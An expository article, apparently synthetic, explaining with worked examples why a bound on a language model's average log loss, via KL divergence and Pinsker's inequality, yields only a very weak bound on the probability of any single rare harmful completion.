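# Turning a bound on average log loss into a bound on any single event's probability

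## What are log loss, KL divergence and the probability of an event?

Given some text, a language model computes how probable each possible next piece is. Developers train it by lowering its log loss, which measures how little probability the model gave, on average, to the text that actually came next. Learning theory can sometimes guarantee that this loss will also be low on text from outside the training set. Does such a guarantee imply that the model will almost never produce one particular harmful completion, such as working instructions for making a poison?

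A few textbook steps lead to a conclusion, but a much weaker one than "fewer than one time in a million". Each step converts one measure of how close two probability distributions are into another, so the measures need exact definitions first.

### Prompts, completions and events

A *prompt* is the text a user submits, and a *completion* is the text the model returns. Models process text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule of thumb that a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so a completion of 1,000 tokens is about 750 words.

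The model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole completion y = (y₁, …, y_L) after a prompt x is therefore a product, which Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write out in full:

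Q(y | x) = Q(y₁ | x) × Q(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × Q(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

Completions that stop early are padded with blanks so that all have length L. Q is the probability distribution over completions given by the model and its sampling settings. One of these settings is temperature, which flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities before each token is drawn. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, with one model and one prompt, sampling produced no harmful completions at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. Developers usually report log loss at temperature 1, and a bound on it does not carry over to other settings.

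An *event* E is a set of completions, such as all those that contain a given harmful instruction. Its probability Q(E) is the sum of its members' probabilities. Nobody can write such a set down, so Nazeri and colleagues define it through a judge, which may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. They also require that if the beginning of a completion counts as harmful, every continuation does too.

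Computing the probability of one exact text takes a single pass through the network. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* for a fixed sentence on how to make chlorine gas. An event E can contain too many texts to compute each one's probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (an assumed but ordinary size), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible completions of 1,000 tokens, so anyone who wants Q(E) must estimate or bound it. They usually can't assume it is zero, because the last step of the network, the softmax function, gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the sampler cuts off the unlikely tokens, every completion in E keeps some probability.

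### Four completions, worked by hand

Log loss compares the model with a *reference distribution* P, the distribution the model is meant to match, such as the source of its training text. Suppose a prompt asks about putting bleach and vinegar in the same bucket, and only four completions exist, each two tokens long. Only the last is harmful, and P never produces it.

| Completion | P | Q | −ln Q |
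|---|---|---|---|
| Never mix | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.9163 |
| Never combine | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2040 |
| Always ask | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.6094 |
| Always mix | 0 | 0.10 | 2.3026 |

The *log loss* of Q is the average of −ln Q(y) over completions y drawn from P. Here it is 0.50 × 0.9163 + 0.25 × 1.2040 + 0.25 × 1.6094 + 0 × 2.3026 = 1.1615. It is also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood.

The *entropy* of P, written H(P), is what the same average becomes when the model is P itself:

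H(P) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y) = 0.50 × 0.6931 + 0.25 × 1.3863 + 0.25 × 1.3863 = 1.0397

The *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) is the average, again over text from P, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)] = 0.1116 − 0.0456 + 0.0558 + 0 = 0.1218

The contribution of "Never combine" is negative because Q gives it more probability than P does. The sum over all completions is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical (Seldin, 2026, *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*).

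The three numbers fit together, since 1.0397 + 0.1218 = 1.1615. This holds for any P and Q with finite entropy and follows from one line of algebra. The log of a ratio is a difference of logs, so ln [P(y)/Q(y)] = −ln Q(y) − (−ln P(y)), and averaging both sides over P gives KL(P‖Q) = log loss − H(P), or

log loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q).

Entropy is thus the lowest log loss any model can have on text from P, and only a model equal to P reaches it. The KL divergence is the model's log loss minus the entropy, and ε stands for its value from here on.

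Q gives the harmful completion, "Always mix", a probability of one in ten, but its row adds zero to both the log loss and the KL divergence, because both are averages over text from P, and P never produces it. Seldin makes this rule explicit with the convention that 0 ln (0/q) = 0. The probability Q gives "Always mix" still affects both quantities indirectly, because probabilities sum to one and this share is unavailable to the other three completions. When P(E) = 0, any bound on Q(E) that starts from log loss must rely on this indirect effect alone.

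Reversing the two distributions gives KL(Q‖P), which averages over text from the model. The model does produce "Always mix", where the ratio Q/P is infinite, so the whole divergence is infinite by the matching convention p ln (p/0) = ∞. The order of the distributions therefore matters, and a bound on log loss controls only KL(P‖Q).

*Total variation distance*, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under P and Q. Four completions make sixteen possible events, and the difference is largest for {Never combine, Always mix}, which has probability 0.40 under Q and 0.25 under P, so TV = 0.15. A quicker way to calculate TV is to halve the sum of the absolute differences in the table: (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15. For the event {Always mix} alone, the difference is 0.10, which is within the bound of 0.15.

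### Nats, bits, tokens and whole completions

Log loss is measured in *nats* when the logarithms are natural, as above, and in *bits* when they are base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits. In bits, the example becomes 1.6757 = 1.5 + 0.1757. Each extra nat of loss on a text divides the probability the model gives that text by e, about 2.72, and each extra bit halves it.

Confusing the two units costs a factor of 1.44. Confusing a figure per token with a figure per completion can cost a factor of a thousand, and that is an easy mistake to make, because developers nearly always report loss per token or per byte. The link between the two is the chain rule. Since the probability of a completion is a product over its tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and so is the log of the ratio P/Q. Averaging that sum over P gives

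KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E [ KL( P(next token | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(next token | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ) ]

where t runs over token positions and E averages over beginnings y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ drawn from P. The KL of a completion is the sum of the expected KLs of its tokens.

At the first of the bleach example's two positions, P gives "Never" 0.75 and "Always" 0.25, while Q gives them 0.70 and 0.30, for a KL of 0.0062. At the second position, the KL depends on the first token. After "Never", P gives the two possible next tokens 2/3 and 1/3, while Q gives them 4/7 and 3/7, for a KL of 0.0190. After "Always", P gives "ask" a probability of 1 and Q gives it 2/3, for a KL of ln 1.5, or 0.4055. Weighted by P's first-token probabilities, the second position contributes 0.75 × 0.0190 + 0.25 × 0.4055 = 0.1156, and the total is 0.1218 as before. Most of the divergence comes from the "Always" branch, which contains the harmful completion,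 but the overall average does not show this.

Small errors per token add up over a long completion. A model that is off by an average of 0.01 nats per token is off by 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates KL divergences between pairs of models from 10,000 texts in the Pile, a public training corpus. Models of the same design with 410 million parameters, trained from different random seeds, were around 0.1 bits per byte apart at the end of training. The texts averaged 972 bytes, so the divergence per text is about 97 bits, or 67 nats. The paper estimates the entropy of the texts themselves at about 0.71 bits per byte, or about 690 bits per text. A small divergence per byte can therefore add up to tens of nats per text, even between training runs that differ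 only in their random seed. These figures don't measure ε, which is the distance from a model to real text.

Throughout, ε is in nats per whole completion. An event is a set of whole completions, so any statement about Q(E) must use the per-completion value.

### Why one in a million

A probability of 0.000001 is usually negligible for a single answer, but if a service gives a billion answers a day, an event with that probability will occur about 1,000 times a day. That volume is realistic, since Chatterji and colleagues count 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold only hundreds to thousands of queries, so a behaviour this rare would most likely not appear in pre-release tests.

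Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do the same sum for a smaller service. A million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, yield one harmful output a day on average. (Their footnote equates that average with the chance of at least one such output, which is not quite right. The chance is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and the two nearly agree only when the average is well below one.)

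In this calculation, one in a million is the average probability over all the prompts the service receives. If only one prompt in a thousand could lead to the event, and each of those had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the count would drop from 1,000 a day to one. The threshold is also a choice, and one in a million is a fairly modest target for a safety guarantee. It may be needlessly strict for a rude answer, but 1,000 copies a day of instructions that could kill many people is plainly too many.

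### The inference in four steps

With the terms in place, the route from low log loss to a rare event looks like this.

1. A theorem, or a measurement on fresh text, shows that the model's log loss on text from P is at most some number B.
2. Subtracting the entropy gives a bound on the KL divergence: ε ≤ B − H(P).
3. A small KL divergence forces a small total variation distance. The usual tool is Pinsker's inequality, by which TV(P, Q) is at most the square root of ε/2.
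4. Total variation is the largest gap on any event, so it covers the gap on E, and Q(E) ≤ P(E) + TV(P, Q).

In the last line, TV(P, Q) is an *additive slack*, a term that does not shrink when P(E) does. For "Always mix", the line gives Q(E) ≤ 0 + 0.15. The true value is 0.10, so the bound is decent. But if the event were a hundred thousand times rarer and the slack were still 0.15, the bound would be too loose to be useful.

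In the running example, a model writes a completion of 1,000 tokens. E is an event that never happens under P, so P(E) = 0. The goal is to show that Q(E) ≤ 0.000001.

Setting P(E) to zero favors the argument. Real training text contains harmful instructions, and a model that matched its source perfectly, with ε = 0, would produce them at the same rate. A log-loss bound can at best show that the model is no worse than its reference, so the bound is most useful when the reference never produces the event.

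According to Chatterji and colleagues, developers build a chatbot by training a model to predict text and then training it further to give good responses, which includes steering it away from harmful ones. The further training changes Q, so a loss bound for the original predictor does not cover the chatbot. It is also much less clear what P should be for the chatbot. The four steps therefore apply most cleanly to the predictor before the further training.

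Even there, step 2 requires the entropy H(P), which researchers can only estimate for natural text. In the bleach example, we could calculate H(P) directly because the table listed P, but no such table exists for natural text.

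## What does a bound on a language model's log loss say about its KL divergence from real text?

Learning theory can provide the upper bound B on log loss that step 1 needs, though under conditions that matter a great deal for safety. We have only extrapolated estimates of the entropy that step 2 subtracts from B.

### How training loss becomes a guarantee

Anyone who has the model and its training text can compute the *training loss*, the log loss on that text. This figure flatters the model, because training adjusted the model to fit exactly those words. A *generalization bound* limits how much higher the loss can be on average over new draws from the same source:

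expected loss ≤ training loss + complexity term, with probability at least 1 − δ

The complexity term grows with the model's compressed size and shrinks as the amount of data grows. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the classic version of the bound, which treats the training set as m independent documents and has a proof only a few lines long.

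Take one model, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and suppose that its loss on a document always lies in a range of width Δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that the training loss falls short of the expected loss by more than t is at most exp(−2mt²/Δ²). But training picks a model after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every model it might have picked. Store each possible model as a file, in a code where no file is the beginning of another, and let a model whose file has S bits use up δ × 2^(−S) of the permitted failure probability. In any such code these shares add up to at most δ. Setting exp(−2mt²/Δ²) equal to δ × 2^(−S) and solving for t gives

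expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ × √[(S ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)]

Compression matters because few models can be stored in short files, so it is unlikely that any of them would fit a lot of data well by luck.

The δ in this formula is the probability, over the random draw of the training data, that the inequality fails. It is not a share of prompts or completions, or the chance that the model misbehaves. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.000001 adds only 9.2 to the numerator, where S ln 2 is hundreds of millions for a model with a billion parameters. So we can be almost certain that the loss bound holds, but it is still a bound on average loss.

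### Prediction smoothing

The proof needs a finite Δ, but log loss has no upper limit. If a model gives a token a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and that token comes next, the loss is 69 nats. At 10⁻³⁰⁰, it is 691 nats. A few such cases, absent from the training data, could raise the average loss on real text well above the training average.

Researchers get round this with *prediction smoothing*. At every position they mix the model's prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary:

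smoothed probability of a token = (1 − α) × Q(token | context) + α / V

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and α is a number between 0 and 1. Every token now has a probability of at least α/V, so no single loss exceeds ln(V/α). With V = 50,000 and α = 0.1, the ceiling is 13.1 nats.

A small α leaves the model nearly unchanged but raises that ceiling. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) balance these two effects in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*. Let C be the compressed size of the model in nats divided by the number of training tokens, ignoring a negligible term for δ. A good choice of α is then about C/(1 + C), and smoothing adds at most √(2C) nats per token to the bound.

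In the paper's worked example, C is about 1/9, which makes α about 0.1. The smoothed model, which the theorem covers, therefore draws one token in ten at random from the whole vocabulary, or about 100 in a completion of 1,000, so nobody would deploy it. The guarantee also doesn't carry over to the original model in a useful form. The original model's probability for a token is at most 1/(1 − α) times the smoothed model's, but over 1,000 tokens this bound grows to a factor of 0.9⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about e¹⁰⁵. So an event that the smoothed model almost never produces could still be common in the original model, as far as this argument shows.

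### From documents to tokens

In the formula above, m is the number of documents, which is too small to give a useful bound for a large model. Finzi and colleagues note that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. To get a document-level bound that beat random guessing, researchers had to compress their models more than a hundredfold, and the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

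Lotfi and colleagues replaced documents with tokens. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them. But at each position, the difference between the loss on the actual next token and the expected loss given the preceding text averages zero, whatever that text is. Sums of these differences form a martingale, and Azuma's inequality gives a bound of the same form as Hoeffding's. The m under the square root becomes the number of tokens, which is far larger than the number of documents.

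Lotfi and colleagues trained their largest modelsLotfi and colleagues used Amber, a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, for the largest models. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 2 bits each, takes 14 billion bits, which makes the square root in the formula 0.064. For 70 billion parameters it is 0.20. If Δ is 18 bits (α = 0.1 with a vocabulary of 32,000), the complexity terms for these two sizes are roughly 1.2 and 3.6 bits per token. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models up to LLaMA2-70B, an openly available model from Meta that writes fluent text. Being non-vacuous is a weak requirement, met by any bound lower than the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. That loss is log₂ V, or 14.97 bits per token for this vocabulary.

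Finzi and colleagues sharpened the inequality so that its leading term is proportional to C instead of to the square root of C. For a C of 1/9, that cuts the multiplier on Δ from 0.24 to 0.11. Their bound on the gap between expected and training loss, in nats per token, is

C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and the quantization gap is the loss added by storing the parameters at low precision. They illustrate it with round numbers: V = 50,000, 3 bits per parameter, and 20 training tokens per parameter, which is about the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget. The four terms are then about 1.2, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1, for a total of about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss itself is around 2 nats per token, so the guarantee roughly doubles it. Over 1,000 tokens, the gap alone comes to 1,800 nats.

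A shorter file for the same model would shrink all the terms that contain C. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shortens the file by recording how to repeat the model's training instead of listing its parameters. The method samples texts from a student model and selects one by a rule that makes the selected texts follow the distribution of a teacher model, which was trained on real data. The student then trains on the selected text. Anyone with the student's starting point and the same random seed can repeat the process, so the file only needs to record which samples were selected. Recording each selection takes about as many bits as the KL divergence from teacher to student at that point in training, which is small when the two distributions are already close.

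For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, this is about 1 bit per parameter, so C is about 0.035. With no quantization gap and the other numbers from the worked example, the total is about 0.66 nats per token.

The figures that Qiu and colleagues state explicitly are for models that read OpenWebText, a public web corpus, one character at a time, with δ = 0.01. On 2 billion characters, the bound on the loss falls from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the models grow from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Guessing uniformly among the 96 symbols would give a loss of 4.56 nats per character. At 20 characters per parameter, the largest model's certified gap is 0.26 nats per character, which adds up to 1,040 nats over a completion of 4,000 characters. For comparison, the 1.8 nats per token above would be about 0.4 nats per character, though on different text.

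In both lines of work, the certified gap shrinks as models and data grow together, and Qiu and colleagues extrapolate that it would vanish if the trend held. Their guarantee covers the student, again in smoothed form, and not the teacher that learned from real data. If the gap did vanish for the model people use, its expected loss would equal its training loss, but that loss would still exceed the entropy of real text by the model's KL divergence from it.

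### New tokens on old contexts

The token-level bounds also average over only the contexts in the training data, where a context is the text before a given token. They keep these contexts fixed and redraw only the next token. Lotfi and colleagues state that the guarantee covers contexts seen in training and does not extend to data with different contexts. Finzi and colleagues, whose theorem Qiu and colleagues use, bound the same quantity. Step 1 requires the average log loss over whole new texts, in which almost every context beyond the first few words is new. A user's prompt is usually new as well.

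A contrived model shows how large this gap is. Suppose a model stores the openings of all its training documents in a lookup table. It predicts well if a document's first 50 tokens match an entry and writes nonsense otherwise. A Bloom filter, a compact kind of lookup table, can recognize every training document and wrongly accept only 1% of others, using about 10 bits per document. With 1,000 tokens per document, that adds 0.007 to C and about 0.1 nats per token to the bound. The token-level guarantee would hardly change, even though the model would fail on 99% of new documents.

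No one expects ordinary training to produce such a model. Lotfi and colleagues argue that their quantity is informative in practice because the next token is usually hard to predict even after a familiar context, so a model can't do well just by memorizing the training text. They approximated the quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes by sampling the new tokens from LLaMA2-7B. It had a correlation of 97.9% with the models' average accuracy on other tasks and 99.1% with their perplexity (the exponential of log loss per token) on other datasets. These correlations are decent evidence that the quantity ranks models sensibly, but weak evidence for a claim about rare events, because a handful of models of the same design will rank in order of size on almost any measure of quality.

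The document-level bounds do not have this problem, because they average over whole new documents. They are the right kind of theorem for step 1, but researchers have obtained them only for models that write badly.

A simpler way to get B for a safety argument is to measure the loss on documents the model has never seen. Because the model is fixed before the test, no file needs to be short and the S ln 2 term drops out of the formula. With a million fresh documents, δ = 0.000001 and light smoothing of α = 0.001, the remaining penalty is about 0.05 nats per token, less than a tenth of the 0.66 above. The bound also covers new contexts, provided they come from P. The penalty still adds up to about 47 nats over 1,000 tokens, though inequalities that use the variance of the loss would lower it further.

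### How the divergence grows with length

One line of theory bounds the KL divergence of whole new sequences directly, so that there is no entropy to subtract. In Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, a developer has n independent sequences of L tokens each and a list of M candidate models, and picks the candidate with the lowest training loss. The theorem assumes that no candidate ever gives a token less than e^(−G) times its true probability. If each candidate uses the same network at every position, as language models do, then with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

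KL(P‖Q) ≤ (1 + s) × KL(P‖best candidate) + [(1 + s)²/s] × (LG + 1) × ln(M/δ) / n

for any s above zero.

The first term is the *approximation error*, which remains even with unlimited data because the list may not contain P. The best candidate's divergence normally grows with sequence length, since there are more tokens to predict, although its multiplier stays the same. The second term is the *estimation error*, which comes from choosing a candidate using limited data, and it rises in proportion to L. If the total number of training tokens is fixed, longer sequences also mean fewer sequences, so this term rises with the square of L.

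Xu and colleagues also prove that no better analysis of the same general setting can remove the linear growth in L. For some lists of models and some sources, every method of choosing from the list has an expected KL divergence of at least a constant times L·G²·ln M / n. This is a worst case, and the divergence may be smaller for natural text.

Theorems of this type are called oracle bounds because the right-hand side contains the divergence of the best candidate, which only someone who knew P could compute. Because that divergence is unknown and the constant is unstated, the theorem shows how ε varies with length and data, on the right contexts, but does not give its value.

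The chain rule also suggests that ε grows in proportion to length unless the model's errors shrink as the text goes on. They might shrink, since a longer context gives the model more information. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured something close to this by comparing pairs of similar-sized models from two generations of Alibaba's Qwen family. They tracked how much the models' predictions differed on fixed passages from books while varying the preceding context up to 32,768 tokens. The disagreement dropped at first, but beyond the first few dozen tokens it fell by only one or two thousandths of a nat per token with each doubling of the context. Disagreement between two models can miss divergence from P, since both can make the same mistake, but this result is still a reason to expect the total divergence to keep growing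 with length.

### Subtracting an unknown entropy

Suppose a test has supplied a trustworthy B. Subtracting an overestimate of H(P) from B could give a number smaller than ε, so step 2 needs a *lower* bound on the entropy. Language models provide only upper bounds, since no model's loss can be below H(P). A better model lowers the upper bound, but we can't tell from any model's loss how much lower it could go.

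Text that no existing model can predict better than chance may still follow a rule. The digits of π, for example, pass ordinary tests of randomness, but their entropy is zero for anyone who knows what they are. Without assumptions about the source, we can be sure of little more than H(P) ≥ 0, so the bound on ε is just the log loss itself.

What researchers do is extrapolate. As models grow, their loss falls along a curve that is well described by

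loss = floor + A / N^η

where N is the number of parameters and A, η and the floor are fitted constants. The floor is the level at which the curve would flatten out for an infinitely large model, and it serves as the estimate of entropy.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made such estimates on two kinds of text. The first was FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages selected for educational quality, in held-out passages with at most 512 bytes of context. There the extrapolated floor is 0.593 bits per byte. The best model they tested, Kimi-K2-Base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached 0.638. (Entropy differs from one corpus to another, so the floor need not match the earlier estimate for the Pile.)

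The model's loss is 0.044 bits, or 0.031 nats, per byte above the floor. That is 3 nats for a text of 100 bytes and about 120 nats for 4,000 bytes. The running example of 1,000 tokens is at least that long, since a token covered about 4.7 bytes in the web pages that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues scored. These totals are rough because the gap per byte may differ with more than 512 bytes of context. The loss of another strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, was as far above Kimi's as Kimi's was above the floor.

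Public web text has a further problem. A model may have trained on the passages used to test it, and its loss on them can then be lower than on new text, or even lower than the entropy. For this reason the second test used English prose from a web crawl of August 2026, with up to 1,024 tokens per passage. Here DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base did best, with 0.334 nats per byte, and the central estimate of the floor was 0.317. The paper also gives a range of floors that fit the measurements nearly as well, from 0.260 to 0.334. Each choice implies a different ε for the best model:

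| Text | Assumed entropy (nats per byte) | Best model's loss (nats per byte) | ε for 4,000 bytes (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, extrapolated floor | 0.411 | 0.442 | 123 |
| August 2026 web, top of range | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0 |
| August 2026 web, central estimate | 0.317 | 0.334 | 66 |
| August 2026 web, bottom of range | 0.260 | 0.334 | 294 |
| August 2026 web, no assumption | 0 | 0.334 | 1,335 |

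The rows for the August 2026 text describe the same model on the same passages and differ only in the assumed entropy. Changing it moves ε from 0 to 294 nats, or to 1,335 nats for a reader who doesn't accept an extrapolation. An error of 0.001 nats per byte in the entropy, far smaller than anyone can now measure, shifts ε by 4 nats.

The zero in the second row results from a cutoff, so it is not evidence that the model is perfect. The fits allowed floors up to 0.352, which is impossible because a model had already achieved a lower loss, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cut the range off at that loss. They call the range a sensitivity check, not a confidence interval, and name uncertainty about the floor as the most important limitation of their results. There is also reason to suspect that ε is larger than the central estimate implies, because the fitted curve shows where bigger models of the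 same families would end up, and a different kind of model might reach a lower loss.

Comparing losses gives a lower bound on ε for every model except the best, without an estimate of entropy. When two models are scored on the same text, the difference between their losses equals the difference between their KL divergences, because the entropy cancels. The better model's divergence is at least zero, so the worse model's divergence is at least the difference in loss. On the August 2026 text, Qwen2.5-72B, which writes fluent prose, had a loss of 0.395 nats per byte, 0.061 above the best model's. Its ε for 4,000 bytes is therefore at least about 246 nats, apart from sampling error over 96 passages and small differences in which bytes each model scored.

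All these values come from measured losses, without the penalty of a generalization bound, so they are close to the most favorable that current models allow. Pinsker's bound on the total variation distance reaches 1 when ε is 2 nats. By the FineWeb-Edu estimate, the best model's ε exceeds 2 nats within the first 70 bytes, or about a dozen words.

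## What does Pinsker's inequality then say about an event?

Suppose someone has a value for ε, or at least a number that it cannot exceed. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on the gap between the two probabilities of any event E:

|Q(E) − P(E)| ≤ √(ε/2)

According to *A historical perspective on Schützenberger-Pinsker inequalities*, the mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved Pinsker's inequality with the best possible constant in his 1953 doctoral thesis. Pinsker's 1960 book did not establish that constant.

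The proof needs only the chain rule and basic calculus. It reduces the list of completions to two outcomes, "E" and "not E", and then compares two curves, following *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2018).

### From all completions to two outcomes

Imagine a judge who reads a completion and reports only whether it belongs to E. Under P the answer is yes with probability p = P(E), and under Q with probability q = Q(E). The KL divergence between these two yes-or-no distributions is

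kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln[(1−p)/(1−q)]

We need to show that kl(P(E)‖Q(E)) is at most KL(P‖Q). This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, by which summarizing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

To prove it, pick out a completion in two stages, first whether it is in E and then which member of that group it is. The probability of the completion is the product of the probabilities at the two stages, so the chain rule that split the divergence over tokens applies here too:

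KL(P‖Q) = kl(P(E)‖Q(E)) + P(E) × (KL within E) + P(not E) × (KL outside E)

"KL within E" compares P and Q only on the completions in E, after rescaling both so that their probabilities sum to one. "KL outside E" does the same for all other completions. Neither can be negative, so kl(P(E)‖Q(E)) is at most the total KL.

In the bleach example, the event E = {Never combine, Always mix} has probability 0.25 under P and 0.40 under Q, which gives a two-outcome divergence of 0.0499. Within the event, "Never combine" has conditional probability 1 under P and 3/4 under Q, so the KL divergence there is ln(4/3), or 0.2877. Weighted by P(E) = 0.25, that contributes 0.0719. Outside the event, P and Q both split 2/3 to 1/3 between "Never mix" and "Always ask", which contributes nothing. The two contributions add up to the full divergence from before, 0.0499 + 0.0719 = 0.1218, and more than half of it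 is lost when we record only whether the event occurred.

Gerchinovitz and colleagues state the same result for a judge that gives any score between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's rating of how harmful a completion is, instead of a yes-or-no answer. They draw a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1 with each completion and count a yes if the number is no larger than the score. The probability of a yes is then the average score, so the bounds below also limit how far the model's average harm rating can be from the reference text's.

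### Two outcomes and two curves

What remains is to show that

kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(q − p)²

Hold p fixed and let q vary. When q = p, both sides are zero. Their slopes with respect to q are:

- for kl(p‖q): (q − p) / [q(1 − q)]
- for 2(q − p)²: 4(q − p)

The product q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, a value that it reaches at q = 1/2, so 1/[q(1 − q)] is never less than 4. As q moves up from p, both curves rise, and kl rises at least as fast. The same happens as q moves down from p. So kl(p‖q) is never below 2(q − p)². (At the ends, where q is 0 or 1 and p is different, kl is infinite and there is nothing to prove.)

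Putting the pieces together gives

2(Q(E) − P(E))² ≤ kl(P(E)‖Q(E)) ≤ KL(P‖Q) = ε

and therefore

Q(E) ≤ P(E) + √(ε/2)

The argument works for every E, including the event with the largest gap, so TV(P, Q) ≤ √(ε/2) as well. Some textbooks write the bound with a different constant. Seldin, for instance, uses the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q, which is twice the total variation distance. The formula also assumes that ε is in nats. If ε is in bits, the bound is 1.2 times too large but still holds.

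For the bleach example, the bound is √(0.1218/2) = 0.247, while the true total variation distance is 0.15. Using only the 0.0499 left after the grouping gives 0.158, so the grouping causes nearly all of the excess here and the comparison of curves causes the rest.

The bound is loose for rare events because it depends on the square root of ε and adds the same slack to P(E) no matter how small P(E) is.

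### The running example

In the running example, P never produces the event, so P(E) = 0 and the bound is just √(ε/2). To bring it down to 0.000001, we need

ε ≤ 2 × (0.000001)² = 2 × 10⁻¹² nats per completion

Over 1,000 tokens, that is an average of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ nats per token.

No language model is close to this. For the best model on web text of August 2026, the central estimate of ε was 66 nats for 4,000 bytes, about 30 trillion times too large. Nor could anyone confirm that a model had met the requirement, because even a tiny error in the estimated entropy shifts ε by several nats. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is also too coarse. A typical loss per token is about 2 nats, and neighboring floating-point numbers just above 2 differ by about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, a hundred million times the required 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

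Much of this comes from the square root. Halving the bound on the event requires dividing the KL divergence by four, and making the bound ten times smaller requires dividing the divergence by 100. Going from ε = 1, where the bound is 0.71, to the target takes a bit more than 19 halvings, each of which requires dividing ε by four.

Taking the square root last does have one mild advantage. If ε grows in proportion to the length of the completion, the bound grows only with the square root of the length, so a completion four times as long has twice the slack. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each token separately and adding up the results loses this advantage. At 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ nats per token, each token gets a slack of 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, and over 1,000 tokens this adds up to 0.000032, or 32 times the target. Meeting the target this way would require 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ nats per token, a thousand times stricter. Anyone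 starting from a per-token figure should therefore add up the divergences over the completion first and take the root once.

The bound is also weak for rare events because its slack is additive. If ε is 0.0002, the slack is 0.01. This is a good guarantee for an event that P produces half the time, since Q must produce it between 49% and 51% of the time. But if P produces an event once in a million completions, the bound allows Q to produce it up to 10,001 times in a million.

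Cleaning the training text therefore barely lowers this bound. If a developer removes every poison recipe and takes the cleaned source as the new P, P(E) might fall from one in a million to zero, but the bound on Q(E) would fall only from 0.010001 to 0.01. Filtering may well make the model safer in practice, but almost all of this bound is slack, which only a smaller ε reduces.

### When the divergence is large

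Pinsker's bound is vacuous once ε reaches 2. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends a less famous alternative that the statisticians Bretagnolle and Huber published in 1978:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(1 − e^(−ε))

The right-hand side is below 1 for every finite ε. The proof is about as short as Pinsker's. For each completion, take the smaller and the larger of P(y) and Q(y). Over all completions, the smaller and larger values together add up to 2, and the difference between them adds up to 2 × TV. So the smaller values sum to 1 − TV and the larger ones to 1 + TV. Now consider the sum of √(P(y)Q(y)), which is also the sum of √(smaller × larger). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its square is at most

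(1 − TV)(1 + TV) = 1 − TV²

The same sum is the average of √(Q(y)/P(y)) over text from P. An average of positive numbers is never less than e raised to the average of their logarithms. Here the logarithms average −ε/2, so the sum is at least e^(−ε/2) and its square is at least e^(−ε). The square is also at most 1 − TV², so e^(−ε) ≤ 1 − TV², which rearranges to the bound.

Both inequalities could be loose, so Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, asks how large the total variation distance between any P and Q can be at a given KL divergence. It is enough to consider distributions over two outcomes, because grouping outcomes by whether they belong to the event where P and Q differ most in probability preserves the total variation distance and cannot raise the KL divergence. The last column of the table gives numerical solutions to this problem.

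| ε (nats per completion) | Nats per token, for 1,000 tokens | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Best possible bound on TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.00071 | 0.0010 | 0.00071 |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.224 | 0.308 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.707 | 0.795 | 0.664 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 2.24 (vacuous) | 0.99998 | 0.99995 |

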